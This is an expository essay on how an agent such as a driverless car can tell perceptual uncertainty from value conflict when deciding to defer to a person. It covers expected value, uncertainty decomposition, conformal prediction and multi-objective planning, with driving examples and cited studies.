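# Telling perceptual uncertainty apart from value conflict when deciding to defer

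## Two reasons an agent may hesitate

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a company, a driverless car or a program that answers customers' emails. Two different conditions can make an agent hesitate. Under *perceptual uncertainty*, the agent does not know which state of the world it is in because its evidence, or the model that interprets the evidence, is inadequate. Under *value conflict*, the agent knows the relevant facts, but its goals or rules favour different actions and it has no settled way to rank them. In either case the agent can stop and consult a person, but it may need to ask a different question, or a different person, depending on the condition.

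A driverless car can meet both conditions in one morning.

### An unclear shape on the road

The car approaches an object in its lane. The object is either an empty box, which the car can flatten without harm, or something that hides a person. The perception software assigns a probability of 0.95 to the box and 0.05 to the person. The car can drive on or stop.

In decision theory, a *state* is a way the world might be that the agent does not control. Here, the object is either a box or a person. An *action* is something the agent can do. Each action leads to some outcome in each state, and each outcome has a score, called its utility. Flattening an empty box scores 0 and hitting a person scores -1000. Stopping scores -10 in either state because of the delay.

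| | Empty box (0.95) | Person (0.05) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | -1000 | -50 |
| Stop | -10 | -10 | -10 |

The *expected value* of an action is the average of its scores, each weighted by the probability of its state. For driving on, that is 0.95 × 0 plus 0.05 × -1000, or -50. For stopping it is -10, since the score is the same in both states. The standard rule is to take the action with the highest expected value, so the car should stop, even though the stop will be needless nineteen times out of twenty.

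The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains the rule with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella scores 5 in any weather, getting wet scores 0, and walking dry with free hands scores 10, so taking the umbrella has the higher expected score, 5 to 4. The entry then changes the three scores to 4, 2 and 8. The outcomes are still ranked the same way, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected score, 4.4 to 4.

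The size of the scores matters, then, and one might suspect that the verdict on the shape hangs on a debatable -1000. It hardly does. With the probabilities as they are, driving on would win only if hitting a person scored better than -200, which is twenty times the cost of a brief stop. Few people would accept that figure. A change in the probabilities is another matter: if the chance of a person fell below one in a hundred, driving on would be the better choice. So the car is short of a fact, and it may be able to get it by rolling closer or trying another sensor. (Decision theorists have a measure of what such a second look is worth, the value of information.)

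Such gaps are a normal part of automated driving. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, pointed out that object recognition is not fully accurate and can miss a person's posture or the direction they are facing. A preliminary report from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a case in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo driverless taxi stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The question had a correct answer, but the assistant wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still extended. There was no crash, and the investigators had not yet determined the probable cause.

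### A truck that fills the lane

Later the car comes up behind a stalled truck that fills the lane. The view ahead is clear and the opposite lane is empty, but the car must cross a solid line to pass. The car has three goals (speed, safety and legality), and each action has a score from 0 to 10 on each goal.

| | Speed | Safety | Legality | Total under weighting A | Total under weighting B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
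| Wait | 0 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Cross | 10 | 9 | 0 | 5.6 | 8.7 |

A *weighting* assigns each goal a number for how much it counts in an action's score. Weighting A gives speed 0.2, safety 0.4 and legality 0.4. Waiting then totals 0 + 4 + 4 = 8 and crossing totals 2 + 3.6 + 0 = 5.6, so the car should wait. Weighting B gives speed 0.6, safety 0.3 and legality 0.1. Waiting now totals 0 + 3 + 1 = 4 and crossing totals 6 + 2.7 + 0 = 8.7, so the car should cross.

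The calculation has the same form as expected value, with weights in place of probabilities, but a weight of 0.4 on safety is not a 40% chance of anything. The car has already identified the state it is in, and a sharper camera would show the same truck and the same line. The car still lacks a single score for each action, which expected value theory takes as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that if utility covers every sort of good, there may be no unique correct way to trade one against another.

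Gerdes and Thornton simulated almost exactly this scene, with an obstacle blocking the car's lane on a two-lane road with a shoulder. Their controller picks the steering and braking with the lowest total penalty. When they made the lane boundaries hard constraints, which the controller may never break, the car braked and stayed where it was, forming a larger obstacle for everyone behind. When they instead set a low penalty for crossing the centre line, the car went around the obstacle, provided nothing was coming. They intended the low penalty for stretches where passing is normally allowed, and warned against it where the car cannot see far enough ahead. Thornton's Stanford thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, applied the same design choices to a vehicle on an obstructed road with a double yellow line.

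Both weightings have defenders. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, Gerdes argues that a driverless car should break a traffic rule only when it must do so to avoid a collision, which is a stricter position than the chapter's. A car that can wait behind a truck has no collision to avoid, so on that view it should wait. Waymo decided otherwise, and its cars now cross a double line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as Bindley (2025) reported in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, explained that the rules of the road can conflict, since a driver should not cross the line but should not obstruct traffic either. Once the company has ranked these rules, its cars no longer face a value conflict in that situation, even if a bystander would object to the choice.

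Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, put a milder version to 18 specialists in automated driving. A car whose passenger is due at a meeting catches up with a cyclist riding at half its speed. There is a double yellow line, and the opposite lane is empty. The specialists all watched the same clip and read the same description, but their answers differed. Only one, the one with a legal background, said outright that the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several said it should overtake despite the line, for reasons ranging from traffic flow to the cyclist's comfort. Some of the disagreement was factual. One specialist noted that UK law lets drivers overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph, and if that law applies, the car can save time without breaking the law. An apparent value conflict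 can therefore result from someone not knowing the rules.

### Handing the question to someone else

To *defer* is to leave a decision, or a question the decision depends on, to someone else's judgement. To *escalate* is to defer by sending the case to a person through an arranged channel, such as a remote-assistance desk. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of agents built on large language models, uses "deferral" more narrowly, for handing over the decision itself, and calls it "clarification" when the agent asks for information but stays in control. The broader sense is more useful for self-driving cars, because much of what they send to people consists of questions. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the car evaluates what the human tells it, keeps control of the driving, and may still stop if it determines that stopping is safest.

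An agent can often look again instead of asking someone. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that reason over several kinds of input and act through a body, describes robots that move to see better and stop exploring once they are confident enough to answer. According to the survey, an agent that can't find a feasible plan may ask for clarification or assistance, or abstain.

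The *principal* is the person or body the agent acts for. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) uses the word for a human who must decide whether to delegate to an AI system, and models the principal's doubts about the system's beliefs separately from doubts about its values. The person who handles an escalated case may not be the principal. For example, a remote assistant may be able to identify a school bus but have no authority over how a company's fleet treats solid lines.

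While an agent waits for an answer, it has to do something, and this is its *holding action*. A car's holding action is usually to stand still, which can obstruct traffic. On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to the state's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may proceed, and wait for the reply. Most crossings went well, and the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to a company statement reproduced by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS). By about 5 pm, however, requests were arriving much faster than usual and replies slowed down. Some cars stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion, and shortly before 6 pm the company suspended its service. Between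 noon and 11 pm, its cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though not all of them at dark signals.

Human attention is scarce even on a quiet day. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. A needless escalation takes some of their attention and may delay the reply to a car that cannot identify what is in front of it.

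The two cases also differ in what the car does while it waits for an answer. It stops for the unclear shape, and stopping already has the better expected value. When the truck is stalled, the car waits behind it, which is one of the two actions in dispute. Asking is therefore not neutral in the truck case, because until the ruling arrives the car behaves exactly as it would under weighting A.

### Four combinations and one threshold

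Facts may be clear or unclear and goals may agree or disagree, which makes four combinations.

| | Goals agree | Goals disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Facts clear | An open road: the car drives on | The stalled truck, with a clear view |
| Facts unclear | The shape that may hide a person | A stalled truck that also hides oncoming traffic |

Goals agree, in the sense that matters here, when every acceptable weighting of them picks the same action once the facts are fixed, even if one goal alone would favor a different action. If the shape is a person, driving on would still save time, but no weighting that a carmaker or a court could accept would favor driving on.

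The awkward case, in the bottom right-hand corner, is an ordinary traffic situation. Suppose the truck hides the oncoming lane. If a better view shows a bus coming, the car should wait under any acceptable weighting, and the conflict is gone. If it shows an empty lane, the conflict remains and the car is back in the blocked-lane case.

Suppose the operator installs a single rule for all four. The driving software has learned from human drivers and assigns a confidence to each action it might take. Whenever no action reaches a set threshold, it sends the remote desk the standard message "Low confidence, please advise." The shape can trigger this rule because drivers brake for people and drive over boxes, and the software cannot tell which it has. The truck can trigger it too, because some of the drivers the software learned from waited and others crossed. The same person receives the same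 message in both cases and cannot tell from it why the software hesitated.

The two cases differ first in what the agent has to ask. For the shape, the person needs a good image and has to say what it contains. The answer is true or false, and it applies only to that object. For the truck, the person has to rank speed against legality, which the image can't settle, and an answer of "cross" might apply equally to every stalled truck tomorrow. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) finds the same vagueness in office instructions such as "complex cases go to a human", which don't define complexity. It suggests naming what the human must resolve, such as a customer's type of need when the system could not reliably determine it.

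Failing to separate the two reasons also hurts whoever runs the system. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and software agents, has the agent attach a category when it declines to act. Insufficient evidence, policy conflict and limits on the agent's authority are separate categories. The protocol treats the rate of such refusals as a signal, since many of them may point to missing tools or unclear policies. An operator with a thousand identical low-confidence messages cannot tell whether to buy better sensors or write a clearer rule about solid lines.

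Labels help only if they distinguish the right reasons for hesitating. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), on AI systems that prescribe medicines, argues that a system should tell the doctor where its uncertainty comes from. If the case itself is ambiguous, the doctor should see a summary of the competing options. If the system has seen too few similar cases, the doctor should see no recommendation, because they might trust a bad one. It is still a hypothesis that clinicians would want this information or act on it. Both labels also describe uncertainty in a prediction, so neither covers a case where the doctor knows exactly what a drug will do but the patient must choose between a longer life and a more comfortable one.

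## Perceptual uncertainty: what it is and how it is measured

An agent infers the state of the world from observations, such as camera images, using a model that assigns a probability to each possible state. This is how the car arrived at 0.95 for an empty box and 0.05 for a person. Perceptual uncertainty can come from observations that fit more than one state or from a model whose probabilities are unreliable. It matters for the decision only if the possible states require different actions, so a car that can drive over both cardboard and foam boxes does not need to tell them apart.

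### Other things an agent may not know

A Stanford HAI article about a textbook on decision-making algorithms distinguishes uncertainty about the state of the environment from uncertainty about the effects of one's own actions, about how others will respond, and about how the world works. A car's camera may give a clear view of an icy road or a cyclist but leave it uncertain whether the car can stop in time or whether the cyclist is about to turn, and a sharper camera would do little to reduce that uncertainty.

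Uncertainty can also come from an unclear instruction. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) considers a robot that has to work out which object its user means. The robot can take another view, ask the user, or commit to an object. If something blocks its view, another view may help. If it can see every candidate and the instruction still fits several of them, another view can help it ask a better question but cannot show which object the user wants.

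Suppose a passenger asks the car to stop at "the entrance" and the building has two, both in plain sight. The car has to ask which door the passenger has in mind, but this is a fact about the passenger that the car doesn't know, not a value conflict.

### Noise in the data and gaps in the model

Machine-learning researchers usually divide the uncertainty of a prediction into two parts. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, as when a photograph is too dark to show what the object is. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from what the model has not learned, as when the photograph is clear but the model was never trained on anything like it.

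The usual way to measure the two parts needs an *ensemble*, a set of models trained for the same task, and a quantity called entropy. The entropy of a prediction is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible answers, and its unit is the bit. A 50/50 prediction between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, and a prediction that gives one answer a probability of 1 has an entropy of 0. The decomposition then takes three steps:

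1. Average the models' predictions and compute the entropy of the average. This is the total uncertainty.
2. Compute the entropy of each model's own prediction and average those. This is the aleatoric part.
3. Subtract the aleatoric part from the total. The remainder is the epistemic part.

The remainder measures how much the models' predictions differ. It equals the *mutual information* between the choice of model and the predicted answer, which is how much one would expect to learn about the answer by finding out which model is correct.

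Here is the calculation for two models that look at the shape on the road.

| Chance of a person, model 1 | Chance of a person, model 2 | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.052 |

In each of the top three rows, the average chance of a person is 0.5. Driving on therefore has an expected value of -500 and stopping has -10, so the car stops in all three cases. The split helps decide what to do about the uncertainty once the car has stopped.

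When both models give 50/50, the picture itself seems to lack the answer. More training on similar pictures would not help, and a remote assistant who receives the same picture may be no surer than the models. The car needs a different picture, or it has to act on the odds. When each model is certain of a different answer, at least one of them has misread the picture, and a person might read it correctly at a glance. The operator should also label that image and add it to the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey of methods, warn that an operator who picks images for labelling by total entropy will spend much of the effort on pictures that are simply noisy. (As with the stalled truck, disagreement among human drivers can produce the same 50/50 from a perfectly clear picture.)

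An agent that can move can reduce its aleatoric uncertainty, so it is misleading to call this uncertainty "irreducible", as textbooks often do. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, points out that more examples of the same kind cannot reduce aleatoric uncertainty but that measuring additional features can. The agent can measure additional features by rolling two metres closer to the shape.

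### Conformal prediction

A model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to its accuracy. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, addresses this by checking the model against examples with known answers. The method leaves the model unchanged, and *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) stresses that the method does not try to solve the prediction problem afresh. It outputs a set of answers that the agent cannot yet rule out.

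The basic recipe, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives it, goes like this:

1. Set aside some labelled images that the model has not trained on, say 500.
2. Give each image a *nonconformity score*, such as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true label. A high score means that the truth surprised the model.
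3. Choose an acceptable error rate, say 10%. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position (500 + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, which is the 451st. This score is the threshold.
4. For a new image, compute the score that each possible label would have if it were the true one, and keep every label whose score does not exceed the threshold.

Suppose the 451st score is 0.40. For the shape, "box" scores 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 and "person" scores 0.95, so the set contains only "box". If the operator will accept an error rate of only 1%, the threshold becomes the 496th score. If that score is 0.97, the set contains both labels, and the car cannot rule out a person even though the image and the model have not changed. Some deferral rules send a case to a human whenever the set has more than one label.

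The set is guaranteed to contain the true label at least 90% of the time, however bad the model is, provided the new image comes from the same source as the other 500. The new image's score is then equally likely to land in any of 501 positions, so the chance that it lands in the lowest 451 is 451/501, just over 90%. A bad model produces larger sets. *Data-Driven Calibration of Prediction Sets in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the same procedure to large models that handle both images and text.

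Gillis and Trappenberg name two main weaknesses. The guarantee requires the new image and the calibration images to be statistically interchangeable, a condition that fails if the operator calibrates in summer and the car drives in snow. The guarantee also holds only on average over all images. If one object in twenty is a person, a method that always misses people and never misses any other object is still right 95% of the time, above the promised 90%. An engineer would have to check the coverage for people separately.

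### Scoring perception and planning separately

A robot can fail because it misread the scene or because it made a bad plan for a scene it read correctly. *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Bhatt, Yang and colleagues, 2024) scores these two sources of failure separately in a driving system. The system used LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model from 2023 that takes in images and text, so the method is of more lasting interest than the absolute performance, which is little guide to current models.

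The perception score estimates the chance that the model has identified the objects in an image correctly. Bhatt and colleagues call it an uncertainty score, although a higher number means less uncertainty. Conformal prediction normally fixes an error rate and finds the set of labels that goes with it. They reverse this by shrinking the set until only the top label remains, then finding the corresponding error rate. For example, if the set of shape labels shrinks to "box" once the threshold drops to 0.95, and 93% of the calibration scores lie below 0.95, the perception score is 0.93. They calibrated on 542 images from the driving simulator CARLA, containing about 3,000 objects.

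The paper describes the score as a lower bound on the chance of being right about a given image. This claim is stronger than the theory supports, because the conformal guarantee holds only on average over images and for an error rate chosen in advance. The paper also applies the simulator calibration to real roads, on the grounds that the model's confidence scores had a similar distribution in both, but similar scores do not establish that the images are interchangeable.

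The planning score is an estimated probability that a plan obeys all ten rules that Bhatt and colleagues wrote in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen and when. One rule requires the car to always wait if there is a pedestrian, and another forbids it from moving forward at a red light. A program called a model checker tested the model's plans for 400 simulated scenes against the rules. Bhatt and colleagues used the results to convert the model's own confidence in a new plan into the planning score.

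This second quantity, called "decision uncertainty", is doubt about whether a plan complies with rules that someone has already fixed. It is easy to mistake for value conflict. In one of the paper's examples, the model is told to turn at the traffic light, but the image is clear and shows no traffic light, so the model may plan badly even though it perceives the scene well.

The stalled truck shows how much this differs from a conflict of goals. One of the ten rules requires the car to stop waiting eventually. If an engineer added a ban on crossing solid lines, no plan could satisfy both rules behind a truck that never moves. A well-calibrated score would be low for both waiting and crossing, and no one could tell from either number which rule the car should break.

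If the perception score is below 0.7, the robot turns its camera, switches to another one, or waits briefly and takes a new picture, repeating this until the score reaches 0.7. This re-observation raised the average perception score from 0.842 to 0.936 on 50 real driving scenes. The average planning score rose only from 0.279 to 0.306, although the gain was larger in simulation. A better view could not make up for how poor the untrained planner was, and even with re-observation its plans had only a 0.316 chance of obeying the rules.

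Fine-tuning, or further training, fixed it. Bhatt and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on all the plans that had passed the model checker and another only on those whose images had a high perception score.

| | Average perception score | Average chance of obeying the rules | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, with re-observation | 0.936 | 0.316 | 0.180 |
| Fine-tuned on all passing plans, with re-observation | 0.936 | 0.933 | 0.048 |
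| Fine-tuned without the uncertain images, with re-observation | 0.936 | 0.959 | 0.025 |

The paper's main gains, up to 40% less variability and up to 5% more success, come from comparing the two fine-tuned models, both of which re-observe. These figures therefore measure the benefit of leaving uncertain images out of the training data, not the benefit of re-observing. The change in perception score is more direct evidence for re-observing.

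The planning score was useful as a final check. In the 50 scenes, the better fine-tuned model produced four plans that broke a rule, and all four scored below 0.7. Refusing to carry out low-scoring plans therefore cut violations from 8% to zero, though this result is based on only four violations.

Bhatt and colleagues varied both thresholds together in simulation and found that higher thresholds made the car look again more often. At 0.5, the car took about 0.3 extra looks per task on average, and its plans had a 0.857 chance of obeying the rules. At 0.7, it took 1.2 extra looks, and the chance was 0.959. Raising the thresholds to 0.9 tripled the extra looks to 3.6 but raised the chance by only about two percentage points, to 0.981.

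*Uncertainty in Action* (2025) also separates an agent's confidence in what it perceives from its confidence in its reasoning. In tests of agents given goals such as "find a pig", their confidence in perception was better calibrated than their confidence in reasoning, a difference that a single combined score would have hidden.

### The case against the decomposition

Bhatt and colleagues divide uncertainty by the component it comes from. The division into aleatoric and epistemic parts is more ambitious, because it is meant to identify which uncertainty can be removed, and it has been heavily criticized.

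*Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a paper on agents built from language models, shows that researchers disagree on what the terms mean. In the second row of the table above, two models are each certain of a different answer. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between models would call this the maximum. Others define it by how many candidate models still fit the data, and would put it close to zero because only two are left. A third group measures how far the image lies from the training data, which cannot be determined from the row.

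Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments by Mucsányi and others, in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. The aleatoric estimate was about as good as the epistemic one at detecting unfamiliar images, a task meant for the epistemic estimate.

Their remaining objection concerns agents that can ask questions. If a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, the answer depends on the country. More training can't resolve this ambiguity, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But it looks reducible if the agent can ask which country the user means. The same is true for a robot that can walk around an obstacle to see what is behind it.

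Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, formalizes this concern in a proof that uses two locations. At location 0, each label is a fair coin flip. At location 1, every label is the same, and a hidden coin flip made in advance determines whether it is 0 or 1. The model is trained only on data from location 0 and has to predict a label at location 1.

The model's uncertainty is one bit. The standard measure counts all of it as epistemic, because knowing the hidden flip would remove it. A single label from location 1 would also remove it, but a million more labels from location 0 would leave it at one bit, because they carry no information about the flip. The two definitions of epistemic uncertainty therefore conflict here, so it cannot be both the mutual-information term and the part that disappears with more training data.

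Young rejects the reply that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data from some source, because it abandons the definition researchers state and because in practice they act as if more of the same data would help. Young proposes three categories instead of two: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source would remove. For example, a fleet that has driven only by day may benefit more from one night drive than from another million daytime miles.

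Young also proves that disagreement within an ensemble can reflect how engineers trained it. Under some training conditions, the disagreement shrinks to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty does not change. Under others, the disagreement is left over from each network's random initial weights, whose scale the engineers chose.

Small ensembles have a further problem. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that a finite number of models cannot produce some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, whatever the models predict. With N models, the impossible combinations all have aleatoric uncertainty of at most 1/N bits. The paper proves the exact boundary for two possible answers and conjectures the same pattern for more.

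This limit affects the example of the shape on the road. If two models average a 5% chance of a person, they disagree most when one outputs 0 and the other 0.1. That is the bottom row of the earlier table, where the epistemic part is 0.052 bits out of 0.286. An engineer would conclude that the uncertainty came mostly from an ambiguous picture, but any two models averaging 5% would have led to the same conclusion. With twenty models, nineteen could output 0 and one could output 1. The average would still be 5%, but all of the uncertainty would count as epistemic.

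Christensen and colleagues also found the effect in trained image classifiers. Larger networks were more confident, and the epistemic share of their uncertainty fell to about 20%. Adding members to the ensemble raised that share. A low epistemic figure may therefore result from a small ensemble, and an operator could mistake it for proof that the models have learned enough.

### What survives

The averaged probability is still usable. The choice between driving and stopping depends only on the 5% chance that the shape is a person, not on the split, and the car can check that figure against how often such shapes turn out to be people.

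The entropy terms also keep a clear meaning, though a narrower one. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) derives them from a choice of loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction. With a logarithmic penalty, the expected loss under the models' own beliefs breaks down into the two standard terms plus a third. Other penalties produce other well-known measures, so many of the rival formulas come from different choices of penalty and do not contradict each other.

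The third term is the distance between the ensemble's average prediction and the truth, which the models cannot compute. If both models are certain that the shape is a box, their aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are zero, even if a person is lying behind it. No internal measure of uncertainty can detect that mistake, so an operator has to compare the predictions with what was there.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) recommends starting from the decision and how bad a mistake would be. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for choosing what to train on next, as long as researchers state which definition they are using and for what purpose. For an agent that has to act now, I would ask what further evidence would change the probability and whether the agent can get it in time.

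### Using the estimate without a person

Two simulations tested whether an agent does better when it can take its own perceptual uncertainty into account and has nobody to ask.

Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, trained agents in CARLA to cover 150 metres behind slow traffic as fast as possible without a collision. The agents could only accelerate or brake. In some runs, the researchers deleted nearby vehicles from what the agent perceived. An agent trained only with correct perception always hit the car in front when it could not perceive that car. A second agent trained with the deletions but received no warning of them. A third trained with the deletions and received a signal that identified the exact kind of deletion in force. The table compares the second and third agents on a test that mixed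 correct and faulty perception.

| | No signal | Exact signal |
|---|---|---|
| Runs completed | 58% | 33% |
| Share of actions that were braking | 70% | 57% |
| Average distance to the car in front | 38 m | 29 m |
| Average length of a run | 3,818 steps | 2,516 steps |

Grabowsky and colleagues emphasise that the informed agent adapted to the situation and drove less defensively. However, it also completed far fewer runs than the agent without the signal. Even with nothing deleted, it finished 60% of them, against 70% for the other agent. Collisions end runs, so crashes may explain some of the apparent time saving. They trained only one agent per condition, and another training run might have narrowed the gap. Still, the agent was no more successful with a perfect signal, and real estimates are never perfect.

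*Risk-Aware Decision Policies for Agents Under Noisy Perception* (Szczecina, 2026) simulated agents searching for food among predators that they could mistake for food. Under the "blind" policy, agents acted on the more probable label. Under the "sceptical" policy, they acted only when one label had a probability above 0.65, and otherwise took a random step. The "verify" policy used the same threshold, but agents spent energy on a closer look when neither label passed it.

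With little noise, agents under all three policies survived for about 700 of the 750 time steps. When half the labels were wrong, the blind agents survived for about 200. The verifying agents lived longest at every noise level. When predators were especially likely to be mistaken for food, the sceptical agents did little better than the blind ones at the highest noise level, where caution without new information no longer helped much. The verifying agents had an advantage by design, because a second look in this simulation always came with less noise, which isn't guaranteed for a real sensor such as a car camera with mud on its lens.

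The verifying agents also starved more often because they used time and energy on looking. Chen and colleagues suggest that an agent consider the resources another observation would use, the chance that it would resolve the uncertainty, and whether the agent could undo a wrong action. The re-observation loop of Bhatt and colleagues uses none of these factors. It repeats until the score clears the threshold, so a car with a dirty lens could stay stopped in the road indefinitely, taking pictures that never improve.

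## Value conflict: when the facts are clear and the goals disagree

The car behind the stalled truck has the facts it needs but no settled way to rank waiting against crossing. This has several possible causes, which need different remedies.

### Five situations that share a name

People use "value conflict" for at least five situations, and the stalled truck can produce all of them.

The mildest kind of value conflict is a trade-off with a known weighting. If the operator has told the car to use weighting A, the car waits and the passenger arrives late. The delay is a drawback, but no one needs to rule on it. Almost every choice has a drawback of this kind, and an agent that escalated each one would have time for little else.

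The operator may instead have a weighting that nobody has put into the car's software, such as a written policy on solid lines. The car then lacks a fact about its principal, as it did when a passenger asked for "the entrance" of a building with two doors. Someone at the company can look up the answer.

Perhaps the operator has never set a policy on the matter. The car can send the same question to the same desk, but the person there now has to make a decision instead of reporting one. Two people on the same shift might decide differently without either having misread a policy.

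An operator may conclude that neither option is better and that they are not equally good either. Such options are *incomparable*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. (The entry calls such options "incommensurable" and keeps "incomparable" for a narrower group.) If two options are incomparable, there is no ranking to discover, however long the operator deliberates. Some philosophers deny that options are ever incomparable, and hold that one career may be better even if nobody can know it.

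Finally, it may be impossible to obey all the car's rules at once. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022), which presents a formal framework for robots, defines a moral conflict as a situation in which no plan satisfies all of an agent's values, moral or otherwise. Some conflicts follow from the rules alone, some from the rules together with what the agent's actions can achieve, and others arise only from certain starting points. "Never cross a solid line" and "never obstruct traffic" belong to the last group because they are compatible until something blocks the lane, so testing them only on open roads would not reveal the conflict.

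One response is to drop as few rules as possible. Behind the truck, dropping either rule is enough, so counting dropped rules doesn't determine which one should go. Grandi and colleagues give the example of a robot that can obey "do not kill humans" or "do not leave the door open", but not both. Each choice sacrifices one rule, so both count as minimal. They therefore rank values in tiers, and the robot consults a lower tier only if the higher ones don't settle the choice. Once someone has ranked the rules, the agent knows what it is giving up and has nothing to ask.

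### How much the operator has to say

Waiting is better than crossing on safety and legality, but slower. The choice therefore depends on how much weight each goal gets, though the car may not need exact weights.

Let *s*, *f* and *l* be the weights on speed, safety and legality, which add up to 1. Waiting totals 10*f* + 10*l*, and crossing totals 10*s* + 9*f*. Crossing has the higher total when 10*s* is greater than *f* + 10*l*, or when the weight on speed exceeds the weight on legality by more than a tenth of the weight on safety.

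Suppose safety has a weight of 0.4, which leaves 0.6 to divide between speed and legality. If speed gets 0.32 and legality 0.28, crossing and waiting both total 6.8. The car should cross if speed gets more than 0.32 and wait if it gets less. If the weight on safety rises above 10/11, or about 0.91, waiting wins however the rest is divided, because even putting all the remaining weight on speed would not make up for the one point of safety that crossing loses.

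The car can choose to wait if the operator says only that legality matters more than speed, because waiting is then the best option whatever the weight on safety. If the operator says instead that speed matters slightly more, the car would need the operator to specify how much more before it could decide.

### Returning several options instead of one

*Multi-objective planning* is a family of methods for problems with several goals. When no one has specified how to weight the goals, the planner returns a set of options, any of which could be best depending on the weighting, for someone else to choose from.

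| | Speed | Safety | Legality | Total under A | Total under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Cross | 10 | 9 | 0 | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| Straddle the line, slowly | 4 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Cross without slowing first | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4.4 | 7.8 |

One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Crossing dominates crossing without slowing, so the planner can discard the second option without asking anyone about values. The other three options are undominated and form the *Pareto front*.

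Unlike the other options in this group, straddling is not the best choice under any weighting. It beats crossing only if legality has more than 1.5 times the weight of speed, and it beats waiting only if speed has more than 1.5 times the weight of legality, which cannot both be true. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) calls the options that are best under some weighting the *convex hull*. Here it contains only waiting and crossing. A planner can safely return only these two if the person is known to judge options by a weighted sum. Someone who judges them differently, for instance by how badly the worst-served goal does, might well want to straddle.

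A planner can also choose between options at random. A fleet that flipped a coin at each stalled truck would average 5 on speed, 9.5 on safety and 5 on legality, which is better on every goal than straddling. But a good average is little comfort to someone who gets a bad outcome, and Hayes and colleagues note that patients would probably object to a doctor who picked their medicine at random.

The usual alternative is to combine all the goals into one score and adjust the weights until the agent's behaviour looks acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that engineers then see the results of only the weightings they happen to try, and end up making trade-offs that belong to someone else, such as a government managing a reservoir. A single score also explains little. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase and its owner asks why it did not swerve. A robot with one score can answer only that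 swerving would have lowered its expected value by 3.451. A robot with separate scores could answer that swerving would have saved the vase but made it 0.5% more likely to bump into the dog. The owner could then dispute the facts, by saying the robot overestimated that risk, or the values, by saying such a small risk was worth taking.

Two of the guide's scenarios match situations the car may be in. In the first, the weighting exists but the planner does not yet have it, so the planner can prepare the set in advance and pick from it once the weighting arrives. In the second, people find their preferences hard to state, but they can look at the options and choose one directly. The guide's example is a reservoir where farmers want water stored for the summer and lakeside residents want a low flood risk. A local council can pick a release plan without assigning a weight to flood risk. The planning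 is the same in both scenarios, so it can start before anyone has found out whether the weighting is unknown or unsettled.

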